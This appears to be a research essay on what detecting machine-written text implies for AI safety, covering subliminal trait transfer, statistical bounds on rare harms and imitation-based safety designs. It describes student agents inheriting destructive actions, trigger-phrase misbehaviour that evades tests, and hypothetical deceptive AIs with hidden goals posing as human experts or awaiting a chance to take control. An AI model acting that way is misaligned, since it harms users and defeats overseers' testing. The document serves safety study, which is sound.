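The case against treating odd statistics as mere style draws on subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite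 animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on that behaviour through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase statements on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words related to the animal. The researchers trained one student model on these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction.

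The first student chose dolphins 19 points more often than the second. For eagles the difference was 11 points, for elephants and wolves 2 to 3, and for owls it was not statistically significant. Sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", also passed on the preference, raising it by 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles.

Training a student in this way is a two-sample test. If both teachers' paraphrases had come from the same distribution, the two students would differ only by chance, so a reliable difference in the students' preferences proves that the paraphrases differed. Yet a search for overused words found almost nothing. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's 10,000 paraphrases and once in the other teacher's. The difference in the teachers' behaviour therefore produced a statistical difference in their text that no reader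 would notice, and training on that text could reproduce the difference in behaviour in the students.

The evidence is limited partly because the p-values in the paraphrase study reflect variation across 50 questions about animals, not variation between training runs, which can be large. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), removing one of 1,200 training examples raised one student model's rate of destructive actions from 8.8% to 27.8%.

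*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on its rank. In tests on open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. A student model trained with the standard instructions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions were present and 13% when they were absent. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

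Nief and colleagues' results may not explain the experiments on OpenAI's models, since OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reproduced the paraphrase result on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a preference for tigers.

Transfer is much weaker between different models than between copies of one model, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). This gives no reason to expect that people acquire a model's traits by reading its text. Subliminal learning does show that harmless-looking differences can accompany differences in behaviour, so finding only trivial differences in wording doesn't establish that two models behave alike. It doesn't show that "tapestry" is a symptom of anything dangerous.

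The agent experiment is the closest to a safety problem. Its teacher preferred destructive actions, and students picked up the preference from examples with the destructive commands filtered out. A second filter, which used a language model to check for meaning, didn't weaken the transfer. But students did not pick up the behaviour from a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding a transferred trait without knowing what to look for. All its tests used one Qwen model with LoRA at rank 8, the kind of setting that Nief and colleagues consider fragile.

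### A two-sample test on decisions

The most direct way to separate style from behaviour is to compare decisions instead of prose. Researchers would give people and a model the same situations and test whether their choices come from the same distribution.

Suppose an assistant has to free up space on a shared computer, and the choices are:

| Choice | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner of the files | 50% | 25% |
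| Delete old files | 30% | 45% |
| Move files elsewhere | 20% | 30% |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (25 + 15 + 10) = 25 points, or 0.25. No change in vocabulary could close this gap. The table also shows that the model asks permission half as often as people do.

In this example, two groups of 100 people drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.08 on average by chance. A model at 0.08 from one group would therefore be no further from it than another group of people would typically be. This comparison needs a human-human baseline, just as comparisons of prose do, and researchers can lower that baseline by asking more people.

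A model could match the human percentages in each situation and still combine choices in ways that people don't, as in the example of British and American spellings. Researchers therefore need several decisions from each person, and they can train a classifier on the whole set. As with prose, they also need to decide whether to compare the model with the population or with individuals.

Getting the human data is the hard part, because it is no longer easy to ensure that the answers come from people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of supposedly human answers online but abandoned it because they suspected that models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as possible bots, then checked the remaining answers against data that earlier researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. Older public datasets, however, may be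 part of a model's training data. Supervised sessions with new questions would avoid both problems.

People and the model also need the same information, tools and time, because a person may choose differently with a minute to decide than with an hour. People may also act differently with real files than they say they would. Records of actual decisions would be better where they exist, but they usually omit some of what the people involved knew.

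If the answers are free text, someone has to sort them into decisions, and style can affect the sorting. A labeller might read a model's polite "you may wish to check with the owner" as asking permission and a person's blunt "whose are these?" as a complaint. Fixed options or logged actions avoid this, though a model may choose differently in a quiz than when it controls a computer. Even a perfect version of this test covers only fairly common decisions, since 100 people will probably never make a choice that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

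## What detection says about the chance of a harmful output

The distance between human and machine text limits how often the machine can cause harm, even harm that is too rare to turn up in a test of decisions. Let E be any event that depends only on the text, such as giving working instructions for a poison or issuing a command that deletes a stranger's files. Let H(E) and M(E) be its chances in human and machine text. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between two such chances, so

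M(E) ≤ H(E) + TV

Suppose people write a certain kind of harmful text once in a million. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.01, the machine writes it at most about 1% of the time. But if a detector catches 99% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones, TV is at least 0.98, so the upper limit on the machine's rate is at least 98%, which is too high to be informative.

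High detectability makes the limit useless, but it doesn't show that a system is more dangerous than a person. It only removes one reason to believe that the system is as safe. One system could write exactly as people do, except that it opens 98% of its texts with a phrase no person uses. Another could write as people do 2% of the time and produce harmful text the other 98%. TV is about 0.98 for both, and the best detector is equally accurate on both, but the first system causes harm exactly as often as people do. A system that refused every request would be even easier to detect and would never write the harmful text.

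Chatbots are clearly more like the first system than the second, since people would notice one that was harmful 98% of the time. Still, training can push a system towards the worst case. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that maximizes a reward while staying within a fixed TV of a trusted person. It proves that the system takes only the highest-reward actions more often than the person does. If the reward is flawed and the highest-scoring action is harmful, the system takes that action as often as the TV limit allows.

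### The limit from KL divergence

Two very different changes can also have almost the same TV. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) argues that we should worry much less when an event's chance rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from one in a billion to 1%. TV is about 0.01 for both changes, but KL divergence is about 0.004 nats for the first and 0.15 for the second.

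Write h for H(E) and m for M(E). Sorting texts into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence between the two sources, so

m × ln(m/h) + (1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL(M‖H)

where KL(M‖H) is the average of ln(M(text)/H(text)) over the machine's texts. In the earlier example of 0.01 nats per token, a text of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5 nats. Take h as one in a million and try m = 0.41. The first term is 0.41 × ln(410,000), or 5.30, and the second is 0.59 × ln(0.59), or −0.31. Their sum is 4.99, just within the limit, while m = 0.42 gives 5.12, which is too high. An event that people cause once in a million texts could therefore occur in about 41% of the machine's.

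A system can reach this limit by writing one of people's harmful texts 41% of the time and one of their harmless texts otherwise. Its divergence would be concentrated in the few tokens where a text turns harmful, and would only average 0.01 nats per token. Another system with the same average could differ slightly from people at every token, through a mild preference for certain words, and cause no extra harm.

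The limit weakens as texts get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, it is about 5% for 50 tokens and 76% for 1,000. It reaches 100% at about 1,400 tokens, where the total divergence is about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, the same as for a system that wrote only these one-in-a-million texts.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found something similar when they trained an open model, Mixtral, to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, less than 0.08 per token, the teacher learned to give empty replies, because the student's replies were then empty too and earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent afterwards added little. In longer conversations with the same total limits, empty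 replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

Pre-training reduces KL(H‖M), which is an average over human texts, but the limit on the chance of a harmful output depends on the divergence in the other direction, KL(M‖H). If people never take some action and a model takes it in 1% of its texts, KL(H‖M) can be only 0.01 nats, while KL(M‖H) is infinite. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out, a finite KL(M‖H) guarantees that the model never does anything that people never do. A low KL(H‖M) doesn't guarantee this, and a KL(H‖M) of 5 nats would allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance in human text to have a 99% chance in the model's.

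Calculating KL(M‖H) requires the probabilities of human texts, which nobody knows, but a successful detector gives a lower bound on it. If a detector catches 99% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones, KL(M‖H) is at least 4.5 nats. For a system that detectable, if a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance in human text, no bound based on KL(M‖H) can limit its chance in the system's text to less than about 37%.

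### The limit from a ratio

The third kind of limit applies to each text separately. If no text is more than 1/q times as likely from the machine as from people, adding up the texts in E gives

M(E) ≤ H(E)/q

Quantilization picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions people would take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this makes any event at most 1/q times as likely, so with q = 0.1, a one-in-a-million event can become at most a one-in-100,000 event. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten one in it. If there are a million apples and we pick at random from the 100,000 that look best, the chance of picking the rotten one is at most one in 100,000, which is the chance if it is among them.

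A ratio limits the expected cost as well as the chance of an event. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reports in *New paper* (2015) that the expected cost of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times that of the distribution it picks from. TV limits the expected cost only if there is a maximum to how bad an outcome can be. A system with a TV of 0.01 might cause a disaster 1% of the time, and the expected cost depends on how bad the disaster is.

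The table applies the three kinds of limit to an event that occurs in one in a million human-written texts. A maximum ratio of 148 corresponds to 5 nats (e⁵ ≈ 148), but here 5 nats is the maximum for any text rather than an average.

| What we know about the machine | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|
| TV is at most 0.98 | 98% |
| KL(M‖H) is at most 5 nats | 41% |
| TV is at most 0.01 | 1% |
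| No text is more than 148 times as likely as from people | 0.015% |
| No text is more than 10 times as likely as from people | 0.001% |

The ratio can be limited even when detection is nearly perfect. Suppose a system only writes texts from one-tenth of the human distribution. A detector that recognizes that tenth catches every machine text and flags 10% of human ones, so TV is 0.9, yet no harm is more than ten times as likely as it is with people. Detection does set a minimum for the largest ratio, because some text must be at least as overrepresented as the flagged texts are on average. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of AI texts with a false-positive rate that is probably below 0.031%, so the largest ratio is probably above 3,000.

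Testing samples can't show that the ratio is small for every text, since a single text that the machine writes far too often would break the limit and the samples could miss it. A guarantee has to come from how the system works. Ratios also multiply over repeated choices. If the machine is at most ten times as likely as a person to make each choice, it can be up to a million times as likely to make a given sequence of six, so a system that makes many decisions needs a limit on the whole sequence.

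### Systems that pass a detection test

Suppose that a system writes exactly as people do, except that 1% of its texts are harmful in a way that human texts never are. The total variation distance (TV) between its texts and human texts is then 0.01, so the best possible detector is right 50.5% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a test of that detector's accuracy needs about 62,000 held-out texts, half of them human, to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level.

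Counting the harmful texts directly is much quicker. The chance that none of 299 machine texts is harmful is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so 299 texts give a 95% chance of at least one. The same calculations for rarer harms give:

| Share of the machine's texts that are harmful | Texts needed to test accuracy | Texts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 million | 2,995 |
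| 0.01% | 620 million | 29,956 |

The accuracy test is inefficient because the detector can only guess about harmless texts. Among 62,000 test texts, about 310 are harmful, and they raise the number of correct answers by 310 over guessing. But chance changes the number of correct answers by about 125 either way. A direct count of harmful texts avoids this noise because harmless texts add nothing to it. If people write a harmful text once in a million times, even one among 299 machine texts is strong evidence that the machine writes them more often.

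A test that uses the detector's probabilities instead of its accuracy would also need far fewer texts, if the detector had learned to recognize the harm. But a classifier trained on 1,000 machine texts would have only about ten examples of it to learn from. Kernel tests also have difficulty with rare faults, such as the occasional gibberish in the earlier example.

Passing a detection test provides very little assurance about rare harms. If a detector is right exactly half the time on 10,000 texts, its true accuracy could still be about 50.8%. Even if no better detector exists, the total variation distance (TV) could then be 0.016, which would allow up to 16,000 harmful answers a day in a service that answers a million requests daily. If a better detector exists, TV could be much larger.

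### Counting harmful outputs

The main weakness of direct counts is that someone must first decide which harms to look for. A count includes only harms that are on the list and that the judge recognizes, while a general test can detect a difference nobody expected. Even when a count finds no harms, some may still occur too rarely for it to detect.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, counted on a larger scale. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as for help writing a deceptive email to obtain banking details, without any special wording to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer per request, made by always choosing the most probable token, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. A second model judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of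 requests that produced at least one:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have a flagged answer even for a model that never gave a harmful one. The figure for OLMo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on OLMo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, and their mistakes matter more when harmful answers are rarer.

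Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of answers needed for an estimate. They made harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes an answer once in 100 times and the original would write it once in a million, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

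### Inputs in tests and in use

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more dangerous. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million times. For the worst of its 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%.

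Suppose requests like the reworded one make up 0.1% of a test and all other requests are harmless. The overall rate of harm is then 0.028%, and a test with 300 inputs would probably contain no such request. If they make up 5% of the requests in real use, the rate there is 1.4%, or 50 times as high. The TV limit applies to inputs too, so if the TV between the test inputs and the real ones is 0.05, the rate of harm in use can be up to 5 percentage points above the rate in the test.

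Researchers can predict risks for more requests of the same kind more easily than for requests of a new kind. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test request was to produce a particular bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Angell and colleagues likewise used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they had split a single collection at random, so this doesn't show that the method would work on requests of a new kind. A model that misbehaves only after a particular trigger phrase could pass any test that leaves the phrase out.

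The limits on harm also depend on the assumption that a text has the same consequences whoever wrote it, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda state in their proofs. This assumption could fail if people trust a machine's advice more than a stranger's, or if a company runs a machine's commands without the checks it applies to an employee's.

Finally, all three limits start from H(E), the human rate of harm, which has to be measured among people in the same position as the machine. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A corpus of student essays contains no commands that delete a company's files, but the students never had access to such files, so the corpus doesn't show how often people with that access would delete them.

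## What detection says about designs that imitate people

Several proposals for safe AI use human behaviour as the standard for how often a system may cause harm. Their arguments have roughly the same form:

1. People in the system's position rarely cause the harm in question.
2. The system behaves like those people, in a sense that the proposal defines.
3. Similarity of that kind keeps the harm rare.

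A detector tests only the claim that a system is similar to people. How much the detector's success matters depends on which people the system is meant to imitate and how closely it has to match them.

### Copying the user

The simplest design is a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does that. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, presents the case for this design and then argues against it. The system imitates one user operating it by remote control, so the user's outputs have the same format as its own. If the task is too hard for the user alone, other AI tools can help, and the system imitates the user and the tools together.

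A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless the user would, and nobody has to list forbidden plots in advance. Taken literally, the quoted claim covers everything the system writes, so a detector could refute it by finding a single phrase, even a harmless one, that the user would never write.

Christiano's own objection is that an imperfect imitator can be a bad one even if it is as close to the person as it can get. Suppose that a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. We can compare a robot that always fails with one that stacks the blocks slowly 95% of the time:

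| Measure of distance from the person | Always fails | Stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (TV) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of the best detector | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AUROC of the best detector | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| KL divergence from robot to person | 3.0 nats | infinite |

Christiano compares a robot that always fails at stacking with one that stacks slowly, which the person never does. He writes that the robot that always fails is the hardest to tell from the person. The two robots tie on detection accuracy, but the failing one is closer to the person on AUROC and KL divergence. The person would prefer slow stacking, so Christiano concludes that we don't even want a guarantee that the robot only does what a person would.

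### The discriminator as a training signal

Adversarial imitation learning trains an imitator together with a detector, called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from people's, and the imitator learns to behave in ways that the discriminator classifies as human. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) developed this method for learning from an expert's example behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the discriminator as learning a cost function that the imitator tries to minimize.

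Suppose an imitator's reward for a text is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimated odds that a person wrote it. A perfect discriminator's odds are H(text)/M(text), so the imitator's average reward is −KL(M‖H). Maximizing this reward reduces the KL divergence that sets an upper bound on rare harms, whereas pre-training reduces the divergence in the other direction. In principle, a discriminator is therefore a better training signal for safety than next-token prediction.

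An imitator of limited ability, however, will work on whatever increases its reward most. Suppose it has two independent bad habits. It uses a stock phrase in 40% of its texts, compared with 1% of people's, and issues a destructive command in 0.1% of its texts, compared with one in a million of people's. The phrase adds about 1.2 nats to KL(M‖H) and the command about 0.006, so removing the phrase increases the reward about 200 times as much. The phrase is also easier to learn about, because 10,000 of the imitator's texts contain about 4,000 examples of it and only ten of the command. If the imitator can fix only one habit, it will fix the phrase, which makes it much harder to detect but doesn't change how often it issues the destructive command.

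Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, describes a similar problem in a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, but the AI can't learn to. The discriminator may then learn that any player who collects a star is human, so the AI chases stars and scores few points, although it could have scored as well as the person. Pagan and colleagues' social media experiment showed a milder version of this, in which the replies selected for being hardest to detect were slightly further from what the user had really said.

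Christiano's remedy is for the person to adapt as well. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person has to complete the task while looking as much like the AI as possible, and the AI tries to look like the person. In the block example, the person would slow down to 10 seconds, and the robot could then match the person's successes. The method works only for tasks that both can do in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot won't learn to move at all. The person also has to understand which differences the discriminator detects, which may require a transparent model or one that explains its judgements.

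The AI learns to match people who have deliberately adapted to it, so the relevant detector is one trained on their adapted behaviour. Being able to tell the AI's output from ordinary human prose doesn't mean that the training has failed. The relevant detector also has to keep learning. Christiano warns that if it trains only against the AI's latest strategy, the two can cycle through strategies for ever. The same weakness made old detectors fail on new models.

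The safety argument for meeting halfway is that no part of the training rewards real-world results and the person is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If the discriminator can recognize catastrophic actions, it will classify them as the AI's, and the AI will learn to avoid them. The argument depends on that ability, which overall accuracy doesn't measure, since a discriminator can be right 99% of the time by counting adjectives.

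### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions people would take. This makes every action at most 1/q times as likely as it is for people, but the quantilizer can still be easy to detect.

A detector can still test whether a system meets this condition, because the limit also applies to the whole set of texts the detector flags. If q = 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can flag at most 10% of the system's texts. Pangram's results imply that chatbots probably write some texts more than 3,000 times as often as people do. Those chatbots therefore can't be quantilizers of the human writing in that test unless q is below about 1 in 3,000, which is too small to give much protection.

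Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so a developer would probably use a model of it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human text, giving it a prompt about a good person who wants to accomplish the task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. Keeping the best of 100 answers makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it is from the model, but it could still be more than 100 times as likely as it is from a person. If people cause some harm once in a million times and the model causes it once in 10,000 times, the chance of that harm could be as high as 1 in 100, whereas the limit would be 1 in 10,000 if the model matched people.

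The post is pessimistic about the idea. The model might write as someone who believes they are good but isn't. Selecting from more samples makes unusual authors more likely, including a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers also takes 1,000 times as much computing as generating one.

*When to use quantilization* also argues that people may leave some possible failures out of the objective they write, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This reasoning is weaker when a model supplies the actions, because the person writing the objective is most likely to overlook habits that the model has and people lack. A successful detector shows that such habits exist.

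### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that hands a decision back to the person when it is uncertain. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person and updates their probabilities as it watches the person act. At each step it considers only the best-supported candidates and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to decide.

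Suppose two candidates remain. One predicts that the person will archive a file with probability 70% and delete it with probability 30%, and the other gives each action a probability of 50%. The imitator archives the file with probability 50%, deletes it with probability 30% and asks the person with probability 20%. If any serious candidate predicted that the person would never delete the file, the imitator would never delete it on its own.

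They tested this in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The clients leave if the recommendations don't suit them. The imitator started with about half a million candidates. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The mathematical guarantee covers KL(M‖H), the direction that limits rare harms, and it applies to the whole sequence of actions. It has three main assumptions:

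- One of the candidate models describes the person exactly.
- The developer sets the threshold for taking a candidate seriously low enough, although the right value depends on how much weight the true model had at the start, which nobody knows.
- An action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator takes it.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic. The guarantee is also very loose. If all the candidates in the travel simulation start equally likely, the theorem limits the total divergence to about 6 × 10¹⁹ nats, but 13.8 nats is enough to turn a one-in-a-million event into a certainty. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the design than the theorem's numbers are.

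Detection has little bearing on this design. Under the theorem, the total divergence can grow with time, so a detector with a long enough record could recognize the imitator even if every assumption held. Current language models work differently, so their detectability isn't evidence against the design.

### Optimizing close to an imitator

RLHF already relies on a simpler version of imitation, because its KL penalty keeps the trained system close to an original model that learned to predict human text. The hope is that the trained system won't do something terrible because the original model imitates people, and people wouldn't do it.

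Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that these steps can't be combined, because KL divergences don't add up as ordinary distances do. If the original model's predictions of people are uncertain, it may give a 1% probability to something they never do and still be only 0.01 nats from them in the direction that pre-training reduces. The trained system can then do it 1% of the time without any penalty, although its divergence from people in the opposite direction is infinite.

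An imitator is most uncertain in new situations. For an idealized imitator that considers every possible program, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an optimizer can wait for an event that has never happened before and then pursue almost the highest possible reward. For every program that describes people, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the event and maximizes the reward afterwards. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the longer one. How far the optimizer departs from the imitator by switching to it depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and doesn't grow with how long the new behaviour lasts. Simple new events become harder to find as human data grows, but extremely slowly.

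An experiment with a language model trained to play a teacher suggests that the problem can occur in practice. With a limit of 10 nats, the system can adopt any behaviour that the original model gives a probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply, so the trained system is probably more than 10 nats from people. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the version with a 20-nat limit 89% of the time.

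Pangram classified text from a Llama base model as human, but such a result doesn't show that a system trained from the model stays close to human writing. A detector that compares ordinary samples can't find a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and training can make that behaviour common. Comparing the trained system with the original model measures its distance from that model rather than from human writing.

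The paper's solution is to keep the system close to the imitator that asks for help. That imitator almost never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a system within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the person. No one yet knows how to build an efficient version, and the paper acknowledges that a strict limit on inhuman behaviour could also hold back superhuman ability.

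### Conditioning a predictive model

Evan Hubinger and others have proposed getting useful work from a predictive model by conditioning it, without training it towards a goal. Users condition the model by writing a prompt whose likely continuation is the text they want, such as an introduction to a careful expert's report on a difficult problem. The human distribution here is the reports that such experts would write, and the model has to predict those well.

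An average over ordinary text hardly tests this. If such prompts make up one in 10,000 of the texts compared, getting every one of them wrong would add at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance. A low detection rate on news articles would therefore be almost irrelevant, while a high rate would be a reason to doubt the model's predictions elsewhere but wouldn't show that its reports were bad.

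Detection could also help check whether a model is imitating a human expert. A model predicts text from whoever is likely to have written it, and on today's web that may be another AI. If the supposed expert's report has the typical habits of a chatbot, the model is probably not predicting a human expert. This check would miss the deceptive AI that *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns about, since an AI posing as a person would avoid those habits.

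### Imitating human reasoning

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It asks that their reasoning follow human steps, though they need not simulate a brain, and that their builders understand them well enough to keep them within roughly human abilities. Conjecture accepts that some parts will work in ways nobody understands, but wants builders to use as few of these as possible and keep track of where they are. Laws and institutions that cope with people should then cope with these systems too.

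Nearly all of this argument is unaffected if a detector can identify a system's text, because a system could reason as people do and still overuse "crucial". Passing a detection test wouldn't support the argument either, since a network that nobody understands can learn to write like a person. But Conjecture proposes its own test: it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with these systems without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. This is a two-sample test on outcomes, so the wording of emails matters only if it changes the outcomes.

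Conjecture has said that it won't share many technical details, because other companies are racing to build powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would then have to accept the system's safety properties without checking them, as they do with existing models. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* says that users will be able to read and edit the steps a system takes to solve a problem. This would help only if the answer depends on those steps. Users could check this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

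### Replies to the detectability objection

Supporters of imitation can reply that a system only has to match people in the behaviour that matters for safety. A system that differs from people only in its choice of adjectives is indeed as safe as they are. But the main advantage of imitation was that nobody needed a list of dangerous behaviours, and now someone has to decide which behaviours matter and measure each one. Layer-removal tests can help to find differences that survive rewording, although they can't show which of them are dangerous.

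Proponents of imitation could also reply that they mean a base model, whose writing is closer to people's than a chatbot's is. This is a good answer for designs that would use a base model. For an assistant, the relevant people may be the demonstrators who wrote its example answers. Alignment researchers disagree about whether imitating demonstrators loses a safety property that predicting web text has. If it doesn't, researchers should compare an instruction-tuned model with its demonstrators, and its distance from web text is no objection. After RLHF, however, the system is no longer simply imitating anyone, so its developers need some other argument for its safety.

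Future imitators may also be much better than today's. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

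The detectability of current chatbots is weak evidence against this argument, because their developers have trained them to do more than imitate. A larger problem for the argument is that the training data contains no situation in which anyone could take total control. A system could match people in every other situation and still behave badly in that one, and the difference would become obvious only when it was too late. No one knows what people would do with that much power, either.

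Cohen and Hutter respond to several arguments that an imitator might develop a dangerous goal of its own. One is that an internal part of the system that decides what to think about could try to seize control of the world to improve its predictions. They reply that this part's choices would never have visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest model it could learn would leave out the outside world's response. Detectors can't settle this dispute, because a system with a hidden goal might write exactly as people do until it had a chance to act.

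Human behaviour may also be a poor standard for a system with superhuman abilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. If so, perfectly imitating human motives would not ensure safety, because people with those abilities might not be safe either.

### Evidence that would fit each design

Each proposal needs evidence about its own kind of similarity, for which a general detection score is a poor substitute:

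| Design | More useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Copycat | The user's and the system's choices in the same situations, including ones where the system can't match the user's skill |
| Adversarial imitation | How often the discriminator recognizes harmful actions that testers have planted in otherwise human behaviour |
| Quantilizer | How often the model that supplies the actions causes harm, multiplied by 1/q |
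| Imitator that asks for help | How often it asks, and how often it acts wrongly, in situations unlike those it has observed |
| Optimizer close to an imitator | Its total divergence, over a whole conversation, from an imitator that never overestimates what people would do |
| Conditioned predictive model | A comparison with reports that real experts wrote in response to the same unusual prompts |
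| Imitation of reasoning | Results before and after replacing people with the system, and the effect of editing its reasoning steps |

Some of this evidence would require a very large number of samples. Suppose a developer wants to show that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes some harm at most once in a million times. The model that supplies the actions must then cause it at most once in 100 million times. Showing that with 95% confidence by direct counting would take about 300 million samples with no harmful ones. Even with the 10- to 20-fold reduction that Angell and colleagues achieved, it would take at least 15 million.
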